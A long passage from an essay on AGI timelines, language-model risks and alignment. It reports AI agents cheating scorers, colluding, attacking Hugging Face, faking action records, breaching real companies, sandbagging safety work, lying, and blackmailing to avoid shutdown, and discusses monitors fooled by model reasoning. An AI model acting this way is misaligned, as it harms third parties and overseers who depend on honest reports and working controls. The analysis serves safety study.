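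Seventeen months later Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which supports Byrnes's argument in one way. People had failed to prove it for 167 years, but that was a poor guide to how close a proof was. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, as saying that one week before the announcement, forecasters still put the date at 2035. If an undiscovered learning algorithm is like the Riemann hypothesis in mid-2025, someone could find it next year even though nobody has found it yet.

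In another way it helps the objector. Companies did spend billions of dollars, though on AI in general, and the problem was solved soon afterwards. This makes it more plausible that heavy investment finds solutions where they exist. If so, it is slightly stronger evidence for the objector that a decade of heavy investment in AI hasn't produced the better paradigm. How much stronger depends on where the money went. If Chollet is right that most of it went into language models, nobody has explored other approaches with anything like the same effort.

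The proof doesn't yet support Byrnes's remark about elegance, which matters because he believes that intelligence has a fairly simple core. According to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof runs to 175,187 files. Rubinstein's guide to the argument takes 265 pages and still leaves thirteen hypotheses unproved outside the computer-checked version. Written out, the proof would take about 60,000 pages, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge has admitted that his figure of more than 250,000 was a joke. He bets that most of the proof is unnecessary, and a shortened version appeared within five days, but nobody knows yet whether the original contains a short, clear argument.

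In Byrnes's analogy, the hypothesis stood for something beyond the reach of the AI industry's current methods. The most important change is that a language model working with one mathematician has since reached it. This could mean that language models have fewer limits than Byrnes thinks, or that they can help find the paradigm that replaces them, and either would bring AGI closer.

A weak point in the analogy limits all of these inferences. The Riemann hypothesis is an exact statement, and a computer can check a proof of it, but nobody has stated the problem of building AGI that precisely. Yudkowsky argues that the methods should carry over to anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. That seems right for improving a system that already works, where one can score each change to see whether it helped. But a new paradigm may score badly for years before it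 becomes useful, and a search that follows the scores would then pass over it.

However, AGI researchers know that general intelligence is possible, because human brains have it. Mathematicians couldn't be sure that the Riemann hypothesis was true, let alone provable, until November 2026. Byrnes regards this difference as his strongest reply to the objection.

### What forecasters expect

In November 2026 Patel wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He still thinks language models have shortcomings. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says he has argued for a year and a half that their missing learning abilities make them less useful at work, and he still rejects the idea that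 a system like GPT-6 could take over white-collar jobs. He changed his forecast because the models had progressed on problems with checkable answers, and he thinks much AI research is like that. So someone can accept much of the case against language models and still expect superintelligence within a few years, if they think the models are good enough to automate AI research.

Others expect a longer wait. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarises a discussion between the researcher Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, gave about a 20% chance that a burst of AI-driven progress would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Christiano, whose style of argument Byrnes was answering, has also come to expect powerful AI soon. Mowshowitz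 (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary that Christiano sees a one in three chance, if nothing slows AI down, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

A late median date for AGI doesn't by itself imply a small chance of AGI in the near future. For example, a constant rate of about 3% a year would give a median of 2050 and a chance of about one in four within ten years. A forecaster with that median may spread the probability differently.

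Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Expecting the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have worked well. Todd had argued in March 2025 that the four main drivers of progress would keep working through 2028. They have so far, but his own numerical forecasts were also too low.

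His scoring is a reason to be wary of late dates, since nearly everyone he scored had expected progress to be slower than it was. But we can't use it to determine when a successor to language models will arrive, because it covers a period when developers were improving a kind of system that already worked. Predicting when something will be invented is a different skill, and nobody has a track record of predicting when such a successor will be invented.

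People who disagree about when AGI will arrive agree more about what to do. Erdil and Kokotajlo both thought a serious plan was needed whichever of them was right about the odds. Byrnes makes the same argument about the far end of his range. People plan 25 years ahead for climate change, infrastructure and their own retirement, he says, so AGI in 2050 would still be worth preparing for now.

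## Can language models do serious harm without becoming general intelligence?

An AI system can do serious harm, such as breaking into a company's computers, without being able to control humanity. People who find the off-ramp claim reassuring usually assume that only AGI can do serious harm. LeCun came close to saying so in Seoul in October 2026 when, as 박 reported, he called an AI takeover science fiction because current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. He is probably right about current AI and takeover, but that doesn't rule out harms like the break-in.

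### What different harms require

A lasting takeover would need nearly every ability that sceptics think language models lack. The system would have to hold power for years against people trying to take it back, keep power stations and chip factories running, and cope with situations nobody had foreseen. If language models can't build on their own discoveries for long, as people can, they would probably lose to people.

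An AI system can break into computers without general intelligence if it has skill at finding weaknesses in software, persistence and a network connection. Language models are well suited to such attacks because developers train them heavily on code and a program can often check whether an attack worked. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) single out cyberattacks as an urgent risk because agents can carry them out on their own. They reject the idea that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and would rather identify specific dangers, such as biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each.

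Sabotage depends mostly on access. A model that writes much of a company's code could leave flaws in it. It could also do safety research slightly worse than it is able to across thousands of tasks, so that no single result looks suspicious. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls this second possibility "diffuse sandbagging". A system with narrow abilities could make it easier for a more general one to do harm, for instance by spoiling the safety work on its successor. Anthropic had this kind of link in mind in 2025 when it assessed the risk of "autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes", as quoted in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

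When a model helps a human attacker, the human supplies the general intelligence. The human can choose the target, judge what the stolen material is worth and change the plan when something goes wrong, while the model does the skilled work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes spies using the company's own model. The off-ramp claim gives no reason to think this kind of harm is less likely.

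In a rogue deployment, agents keep running without their developer's knowledge or permission. This would be harder than a single intrusion, because the agents would need to stay hidden and keep themselves supplied with computing power, but easier than a takeover, because they wouldn't need to govern anything. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of rogue deployment inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

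### The incidents of 2026

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can hack into software through a specified weakness. OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from one another. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

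Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. Within hours they could produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they expected the automated scorer to read the record of their actions and disqualify them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the agents' existing answers would have passed.

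The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the group's research into cheating to be useful, and because they tended to help other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. At least one agent refused, while others gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group.

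Together, the agents reached milestones that METR thinks even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. But in the period METR studied, they did not find the general-purpose cheat they were looking for. They sometimes came into conflict instead of cooperating, and the attack faded on 12 July after many runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators. The agents were skilled and persistent, but they badly misjudged their own situation.

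METR could establish only a limited amount. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact confidential information, and the transcripts were so long that METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The scope did not include whether the agents being studied would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour.

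At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. In August it found a fourth, which had happened in January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts turned up nothing else as serious. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left Claude connected.

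Anthropic considers the case of Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model published malicious software in a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used what it gained to enter a security company's database. A second model, used only for internal research, stopped when it realised its target was real, although it usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of the episode. A third, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it.

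Meta and Google have confirmed similar incidents. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026) reported that Meta's and Google's models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

None of these systems was close to AGI. METR (2026) had tested Mythos 5 in June and judged it probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about what to measure. It could still break into a real company. The damage has been limited so far, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe the agents as far from causing serious harm and incompetent at hiding their traces. The incidents show that present models have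 the skill and persistence needed for a serious intrusion. They don't show how much damage the models could do if they tried to cause it, because these agents were pursuing test scores.

### LeCun's explanation

LeCun told Forlini that the agents did what they had been asked to do, in badly designed test environments, and that the incidents were "totally preventable". There is a lot of evidence that they were preventable. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, writes that a team at OpenAI saw an agent posting to an unauthorised message board in late May and did nothing. The company acted only in early July, after the agents' traffic had crashed a server, and it rebuilt the machine without fixing a security flaw that had been public for weeks. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic thinks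 its own incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet.

The claim that the agents did what they were asked is less convincing. OpenAI asked them to exploit particular weaknesses in particular programs. Nobody asked them to fool the scorer, and they wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope.

Anthropic at first took a position close to LeCun's, then moved away from it. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. It then reran the Mythos 5 transcript from various points, changing the evidence in front of the model. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but its behaviour barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies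 of the same model, shown the evidence without the preceding context, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. After this analysis, Anthropic concluded that the behaviour was misaligned, because the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and were willing to risk harm to finish a task.

LeCun's account fits some cases better than others. When Anthropic added clues that Opus 4.7 had no permission to attack its target, the model attacked much less often, which suggests that it had partly misunderstood its instructions. Anthropic also found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in any of the four cases, no coordination with other agents and no attempt to hide evidence. At OpenAI, many agents tried to falsify the records of their actions, but METR found that their written reasoning was always about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. These findings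 are some evidence that the agents were not secretly plotting against humanity.

The two accounts are mostly compatible. A badly built test environment gave the agents an opportunity, and their training left them inclined to take it. Fixing either the environment or the training would probably have prevented most of the harm. LeCun is wrong only in treating the flawed environment as a reason to dismiss the role of training.

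In at least one incident, testers had deliberately given the model access to the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions this test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. Ordinary use is more like this case than like a sealed test, because customers buy agents to work on real websites, files and accounts. Anthropic expects the behaviour to be rare when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, and the models in its own tests ran without the safeguards it ships to customers. It found that the safeguards on a later product would have blocked its three main incidents.

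Safeguards can fail too. In a test by Anthropic, a newer monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing was real. Anthropic's live monitors did catch the behaviour. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with AI's abilities, admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

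Gary Marcus shares LeCun's low opinion of language models but draws the opposite conclusion about their safety. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, Marcus (2026) argues that nobody can trust the current generation of agents, so companies should withdraw them until they are fixed, as they would a car with defective brakes. A car can be dangerous without being intelligent, and in his argument the weaknesses of language models are a source of danger as long as companies keep connecting them to important systems.

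### Why the risk is low for now

In August 2026, Anthropic published its assessment of the chance that misalignment in its models would lead to catastrophe. A security blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It then argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of any harm the models attempted.

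METR's staff reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of alignment training and safeguards. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

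METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR's conclusions didn't change. In October 2025, METR had agreed that the risk from earlier models was low, partly because their capabilities were limited.

This kind of safety lasts only as long as the limits do. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100 million runs a year and one run in a million includes an attempt at something disastrous, which makes 100 attempts. (The numbers are invented.) If each attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds within the year is about 0.1%. Now give a better model the same inclinations and a one in 100 chance of success. The yearly figure becomes

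1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The model's motives have not changed. If better training then cut the number of attempts by 90%, the figure would still be about 10%, nearly 100 times its starting value.

Training seems to be helping. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how far this result applies to the real world. An improvement of that size would not offset a large increase in what the models can get away with.

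METR relied on different limits from the ones off-ramp sceptics have in mind. Byrnes doubts that language models can build new fields of knowledge on their own discoveries. The agents in the 2026 incidents were bad at covering their tracks and at understanding their own situation, and a model could get better at both without founding a new science. The OpenAI agents had already begun to work on covering their tracks by developing tools for faking parts of their own records, and METR found small-scale fakes in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Language models might therefore never become general intelligence and still lose the limits that keep them safe today.

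It's also getting harder to tell how much of that protection is left. In June, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper bound on its abilities. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research had become harder to measure as they grew. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

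If a successor to language models removes the limits that sceptics describe, it will also remove the main reason to think a misaligned AI couldn't hold on to power. LeCun expects the change to be gradual, because AI develops step by step in many fields. He said in Seoul that, with proper standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets. A gradual change would give developers time to build safeguards that don't depend on models being weak. Anthropic is less sure they will have that time, and lists among the limitations of its own risk assessment the possibility that models' abilities and inclinations will change suddenly with scale.

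## What makes language models comparatively easy to align?

Today's language models have done little damage partly because they are weak, which may not last. The way they learn may be another reason. Pretraining teaches a model to produce what people would write, so it picks up people's habits and manners along with their knowledge. If this is right, imitative learning (gaining abilities by learning to produce what humans would produce in the same situation) makes an AI safer as well as more capable, and a successor that learned in some other way would lose that safety benefit.

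### The man in the queue

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that pretraining turns a language model's observations directly into behaviour. When the model sees that the next letter of a text is "a", training makes it more likely to write "a" in that position. Byrnes says that nothing like this happens in people. When you listen to someone, your brain predicts sounds, but to speak it has to send commands to your mouth, and no simple rule converts one into the other. People copy each other only when something makes them want to. You may take up skateboarding if somebody you admire does, but probably not if you despise them.

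Suppose you see a man called Ahmed queue and get an ice cream, and nobody minds that he was there. Byrnes says someone with no social instincts would learn only the facts of what Ahmed wanted, how he got it and how other people reacted. Such a person would join the queue if they already wanted ice cream and thought queueing was a good way to get it. Most people also pick up some sense of whether queueing there is socially acceptable, and they do this so automatically that they find it hard to imagine someone who doesn't.

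A language model would learn from Ahmed differently. If its training text describes thousands of people who want ice cream and go to the back of the queue, it will learn to predict queuing, and an agent built on it will tend to queue. By contrast, a learner who takes in only facts will queue when that is the easiest way to get ice cream and push in when nobody can stop it. Byrnes points out that an agent may find cooperation worthwhile 95% of the time and still have no reason to cooperate the other 5%.

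This affects what we can infer from good behaviour. A stranger who is kind to you is probably not plotting against you, and you can infer this because you know roughly what people are like. Byrnes thinks the same inference is reasonable for a model whose behaviour comes from people. The inference would be a mistake with an AI that had learned to be kind only because it was rewarded for kindness.

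Three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), propose a more detailed version in *The Persona Selection Model*. They suggest that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Some of their evidence is odd behaviour that nobody would have trained for. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors", and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. They also cite patterns of activity inside the networks that appear when a model reads about secretive or sarcastic people. When researchers artificially activated those patterns, the Assistant became secretive or sarcastic.

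But the training text also includes bad characters. When somebody started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, the standard goal of a rogue AI in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that later training had encouraged this particular goal.

### How much of the ability comes from imitation

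The argument is only as strong as pretraining's share of the model's ability. Byrnes puts that share at about 99% and illustrates it with made-up chances that a model answers a difficult request for a proof correctly. One way to compare the stages is in bits, where each doubling of the chance counts as one bit:

bits = log₂(chance after the stage ÷ chance before it)

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Bits added |
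|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 |
| Training on human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| RL from verifiable rewards | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies 156 of the 164 bits, or 95%. That is a little below Byrnes's 99%, but it supports his main point. A network with random weights would essentially never produce a proof, so reinforcement learning would have no success to strengthen. After pretraining, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. Byrnes concludes that later training mostly favours some pretrained patterns over others and seldom builds new ones.

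The 95% depends heavily on an arbitrary starting point, however. A random network with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives each one a probability of about 10⁻⁵, so 10⁻⁵⁰ is roughly its chance of producing ten particular tokens. Its chance of producing a particular 1,000-token proof would be about 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. From that starting point, pretraining would supply about 16,600 bits, and the share of the later stages would fall from 5% to 0.05%, although they had done the same work. Most of pretraining's bits come from getting the model to write recognisable mathematics at all.

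Counting bits also understates how useful the later stages of training are. By Byrnes's figures, getting a correct proof would take about 1,000 attempts with the pretrained model and three or four with the finished one. Later training supplies 5% of the bits but makes the model 300 times as likely to succeed.

A harder problem would also change the split. Suppose a pretrained model has one chance in a trillion of solving it, and later training raises that to 30%. Starting again from 10⁻⁵⁰, later training supplies 38 of the 164 bits, or 23%. Labs want their models to solve problems that pretrained models practically never solve, so this case matters more as the models improve.

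The most important limitation for safety is that a few bits can change a model's character. If later training can raise the chance of a correct proof from 0.1% to 30%, a similar amount of training in the wrong direction could do the same for cheating that the pretrained model does once in 1,000 attempts. Pretraining supplies a large share of the bits, so a model is likely to behave like people in some way, but this doesn't determine which human behaviour it will resemble.

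Developers can limit how far feedback training moves a model. In a common version, they train it to maximise

reward − β × *D*

where *D* measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the pretrained ones, and β sets how heavily that counts. The ideal result multiplies each answer's pretrained probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales. Suppose a pretrained model answers curtly 80% of the time and politely 20%, the reward is 1 for polite answers and 0 for curt ones, and β is 0.5. The polite share rises to 65%. A strange answer that the pretrained model would give once in a million times, and that also earns a reward of 1, rises only to about three in a million.

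Byrnes counts this penalty in language models' favour because it keeps them close to human behaviour and developers want it anyway to keep the models competent. Without it, feedback training produces nonsense that happens to score well, such as the same word repeated over and over. RL from verifiable rewards uses much more computing than feedback training, but Byrnes believes most of that goes into generating attempts and relatively little into changing the weights. He adds that this may stop being true as labs scale up this kind of RL, and that people should then worry more about deception.

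### Plain words and readable reasoning

Language models also understand instructions in ordinary language. Before ChatGPT, safety researchers often worried about a "literal genie", an AI that would follow an instruction literally and ignore its obvious meaning. If asked for paperclips, it might wipe out humanity to make room for paperclip factories. A language model would respond to the same request in roughly the way a person would.

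Matthew Barnett argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that language models solve part of an old problem. Nobody could write down a complete definition of a good outcome, but a developer can now describe an outcome to a model and ask whether it is good or bad. Barnett acknowledges that this would not make an AI care about the answer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was unethical and outside their task, then carried it out. Plain-language instructions still rule out failures in which a machine misunderstands what people want, which remain possible for a learner whose reward function is a few lines of code.

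Today's models also do much of their reasoning in text that people can read. Because a model has a fixed number of layers, it has to do at least part of a long chain of reasoning in text. When researchers used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger model for cheating, it caught 60% of cases by reading only the model's actions and 95% by reading its reasoning too.

A model's written reasoning can mislead. The model may decide before it starts writing and then write a justification, although this seems to happen mostly on problems easy enough to solve without written reasoning. A monitor can also accept misleading reasoning, as one of Anthropic's did when tested on the Mythos 5 intrusion. Developers could lose the ability to read a model's reasoning altogether. They could let the model feed its internal activity back to its early layers without turning it into words, which might be more efficient. Or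 they could penalise bad thoughts during training, which may teach the model to stop writing them down. Byrnes says companies keep accidentally exposing written reasoning to the reward.

Language models have also improved gradually, with each release in public use before the next, so developers have been able to correct problems while the models were fairly weak. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, writes that in 2025 the early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning behaved badly enough to make him nervous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on software tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most such models were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic trained later models on examples aimed at blackmail and similar behaviour, and this behaviour fell to almost nothing in its tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

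### Predictors or imitators

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that pretraining teaches models to predict human text, not to imitate the people who wrote it. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes, such as 3,233, 61, 53. The writer only had to multiply 61 by 53, but a model that sees 3,233 must find its factors to predict the rest, which is much harder when the numbers are large. Predicting a human error is also different from making one. An actress who convincingly plays a careless person has to know which mistakes that person would make, but she need not be careless herself.

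If Yudkowsky is right, the imitation argument has two problems. Learning from human text would not keep a model's abilities at a human level, because training would keep rewarding better prediction beyond that point. And a model that had learned to predict people might think quite unlike them, so the decency of the character it plays would be poor evidence about the model itself.

The claim about ability is sound. Even a critic who thought a step in the essay's reasoning was invalid accepted that predicting text keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level. The claim about minds has much less support. Another commenter noted that the essay shows the training task is prediction, while its title makes a claim about what the trained models are. Training a model on a difficult task does not guarantee that it will master the task. Given a huge product of primes, a real model spreads its probability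 over many guesses at the factors, which leaves some prediction error.

Byrnes replies that people can expect something and then decide separately what to do about it, based on what they want. He thinks Yudkowsky's actress predicts in this human way, whereas in a pretrained model predicting the next word and producing it are the same operation. Pretraining also seems unlikely to give the actress aims of her own, because the model's guesses don't affect what text comes next, so training never rewards it for steering events.

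In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Alexander argues that people are predictors of what they will sense next at the same level that an AI is a next-token predictor, yet nobody concludes that people have no other wants. This argument counters the dismissal of language models as mere predictors, but it also slightly weakens Byrnes's reply, because it implies that a simple training task can produce a mind with wants that were not part of the task.

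Marks and colleagues contrast a view in which the model has aims of its own and only plays the Assistant with one in which the model is like an operating system and the Assistant is a character running on it. They don't know how completely the character explains what an AI assistant does, or how the answer might change with further training.

### When the situation changes

Good behaviour learned from human text might still fail in situations the text did not cover. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, made death threats to users, and people still find prompts that get models to ignore their rules. Much of the training text is also fiction or raw data, so even a perfect imitator of it would not behave like a typical person.

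Feedback training has a related weakness. Suppose 60% of a pretrained model's behaviour is decent and would stay decent, 2% is decent only until a chance to do harm comes along, and 38% is rude or incoherent. (The numbers are invented, but the three categories are Byrnes's.) Selecting for decent behaviour removes the 38%, so the first kind makes up about 97% of what remains and the second about 3%. Both shares grow because raters cannot tell the two kinds apart. The 30 to 1 ratio between them comes entirely from pretraining, which is why Byrnes cares so much about what might erode it.

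One experiment suggests that alignment can erode quickly. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and the models began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. The persona account explains this fairly well. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is more likely than average to be malicious, so training on those answers makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. When the researchers changed the prompts to ask for insecure code explicitly, the models that wrote it did not become broadly misaligned, because writing it on request is not a sign of malice.

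The result supports the idea that models carry over human patterns of character, and a developer who understands the pattern can use it. But it also means that a narrow mistake in training can change a model's whole character. Leike similarly admits in a footnote that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable.

Byrnes's estimate of pretraining's share may also be going out of date. He cited several papers from 2025 that played down the contribution of reinforcement learning, but a commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objected that such evidence would not stay relevant for long, since labs were using more and more reinforcement learning. The same commenter offered the optimists a better argument, that a model could become good at pursuing goals and still have human-like ones, because reinforcement learning would be building on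 a human base. The effect of reinforcement learning on models' behaviour so far can be partly measured, and the results are mixed.

### The optimists of 2026

In January 2026 Leike wrote that he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been. His main evidence came from automated audits. One model puts the model under test into a scenario, such as working as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get it to misbehave. Another model then judges the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored as much more aligned in these audits than the models Anthropic had released four months earlier, and Opus 4.5 did better still, even though the amount of reinforcement learning was increasing. Models from OpenAI and Google also improved.

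A model might do well in an audit because it recognises that it is being tested. Leike says Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that was making Opus 4.5 better at noticing tests. Afterwards the model noticed tests less often and behaved better, whereas one would expect it to behave worse if its good behaviour had been a performance. He concedes that the audits are very imperfect.

Other assessments are also positive, but more doubtful. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) describes models as becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most current models pretty well aligned, and would find it a close call whether to trust the considered wishes of Claude 3 Opus or those of an average person. Another researcher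 argued that the tools we have now will probably be enough. A commenter replied that, by Anthropic's own figures, Opus 4.5 cheated on 35% of impossible tasks even when the prompt asked it to say that a task couldn't be done.

Evidence from the second half of 2026 has weakened the optimists' case. Leike wrote six months before the Hugging Face attack, and METR's October review attributed little of the low risk to alignment training. The audits may well have been right about how the models usually behave, but they are weaker evidence about rare behaviour in long tasks involving thousands of agents.

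Leike also describes the present as "easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Once they can't, developers will have trouble making good training examples or checking whether a fix has worked. He plans to avoid tackling that problem directly by building a model that is as good as people at alignment research, and trustworthy enough to do it, then having it work out how to align something smarter. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, puts more weight on how hard people try. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he thinks political will and heavy investment in safety could cut the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

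In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (June 2026), Byrnes tries to explain why people who study these questions carefully disagree so much. He argues that people who think hard about superintelligence have strong reasons to expect it to be ruthless unless somebody finds a new alignment technique, while those who think hard about current language models have good reasons to believe that existing techniques work well enough now and may continue to. These claims are compatible because he doesn't expect language models to become superintelligent.

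Byrnes criticises Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares for using today's models as proof that alignment has failed. He argues that the models are nice in some settings and hostile or strange in others, which suggests that future models might be badly misaligned but not that they certainly will be. To show that they will be, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to rule out every available remedy, and labs have not yet properly tried the obvious ones. Labs could fix the training environments that reward cheating. They could also limit RL from verifiable rewards, or follow it with another round of feedback training in which conscientious experts spend hours judging each answer. Byrnes has no strong opinion on whether these remedies would last.

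Byrnes complains that the optimists expect language models to keep building new knowledge indefinitely without explaining how. As in his sealed box, the models would have to train on some test of which ideas work, and Byrnes argues that enough of this training will make the niceness inherited from pretraining fade. Leike's plan needs the niceness to last only until a model can do alignment research as well as people can. Whether it would last that long depends on how much reinforcement learning it takes to reach that point and how fast that training weakens the human influence, and nobody has measured either.

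## Why might a brain-like reinforcement-learning AGI be harder to align?

Language models start with human habits, which later training may or may not remove, but Byrnes expects their successor to start without any. He calls it brain-like AGI, a future AGI that works on the same algorithmic principles as the human brain. It wouldn't copy anybody's brain and need not have human drives, but it would learn from its own experience in roughly the way people do. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes describes it as a kind of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet, closer for safety purposes to MuZero than to a chatbot. MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and Atari games by planning with a model of each game that it learned itself.

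### One decision, step by step

The design comes from Byrnes's theory of human motivation in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6. Big picture of motivation*. He warns that the theory is his own view and that neuroscience never has a consensus. The system has four main parts. A world model holds what the system has learned about how things work, and improves by predicting what the system will sense next. A planner uses the model to produce thoughts, including possible plans. A critic estimates how good each thought is. A reward function, which programmers would write in code, reacts to what actually happens and corrects the critic.

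Byrnes thinks the human brain's planner and world model are mostly in the cortex, and its critic is in the striatum, a region deep in the brain. He places the reward function in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which respond to things like pain, hunger and the sight of a snake. When a child touches a hot stove and feels pain, the critic learns from it, and afterwards even the thought of touching the stove seems bad.

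Suppose a company has a brain-like AGI sell kettles on its website. The programmers write a reward function that gives one point for every pound of profit and takes away 20 points for every complaint. Each kettle brings in £10. The AGI has learned that the switch on one kettle sometimes sticks, and a customer asks whether that kettle is reliable. The planner thinks of one reply after another, much as you might decide to go to the gym and then wonder about the café, and the critic scores each one. (The numbers are invented.)

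| Plan | Chance of a sale | Chance of a complaint | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the customer about the switch | 40% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Say the kettle is reliable | 90% | 9% | 7.2 |
| Say the kettle is reliable and make the complaints form hard to find | 90% | 1% | 8.8 |

The planner drops the honest reply when a lie scores higher, then drops the plain lie when it thinks of hiding the form. If the customer buys the kettle and never complains, the reward function gives 10 points and the critic adjusts its estimate:

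new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

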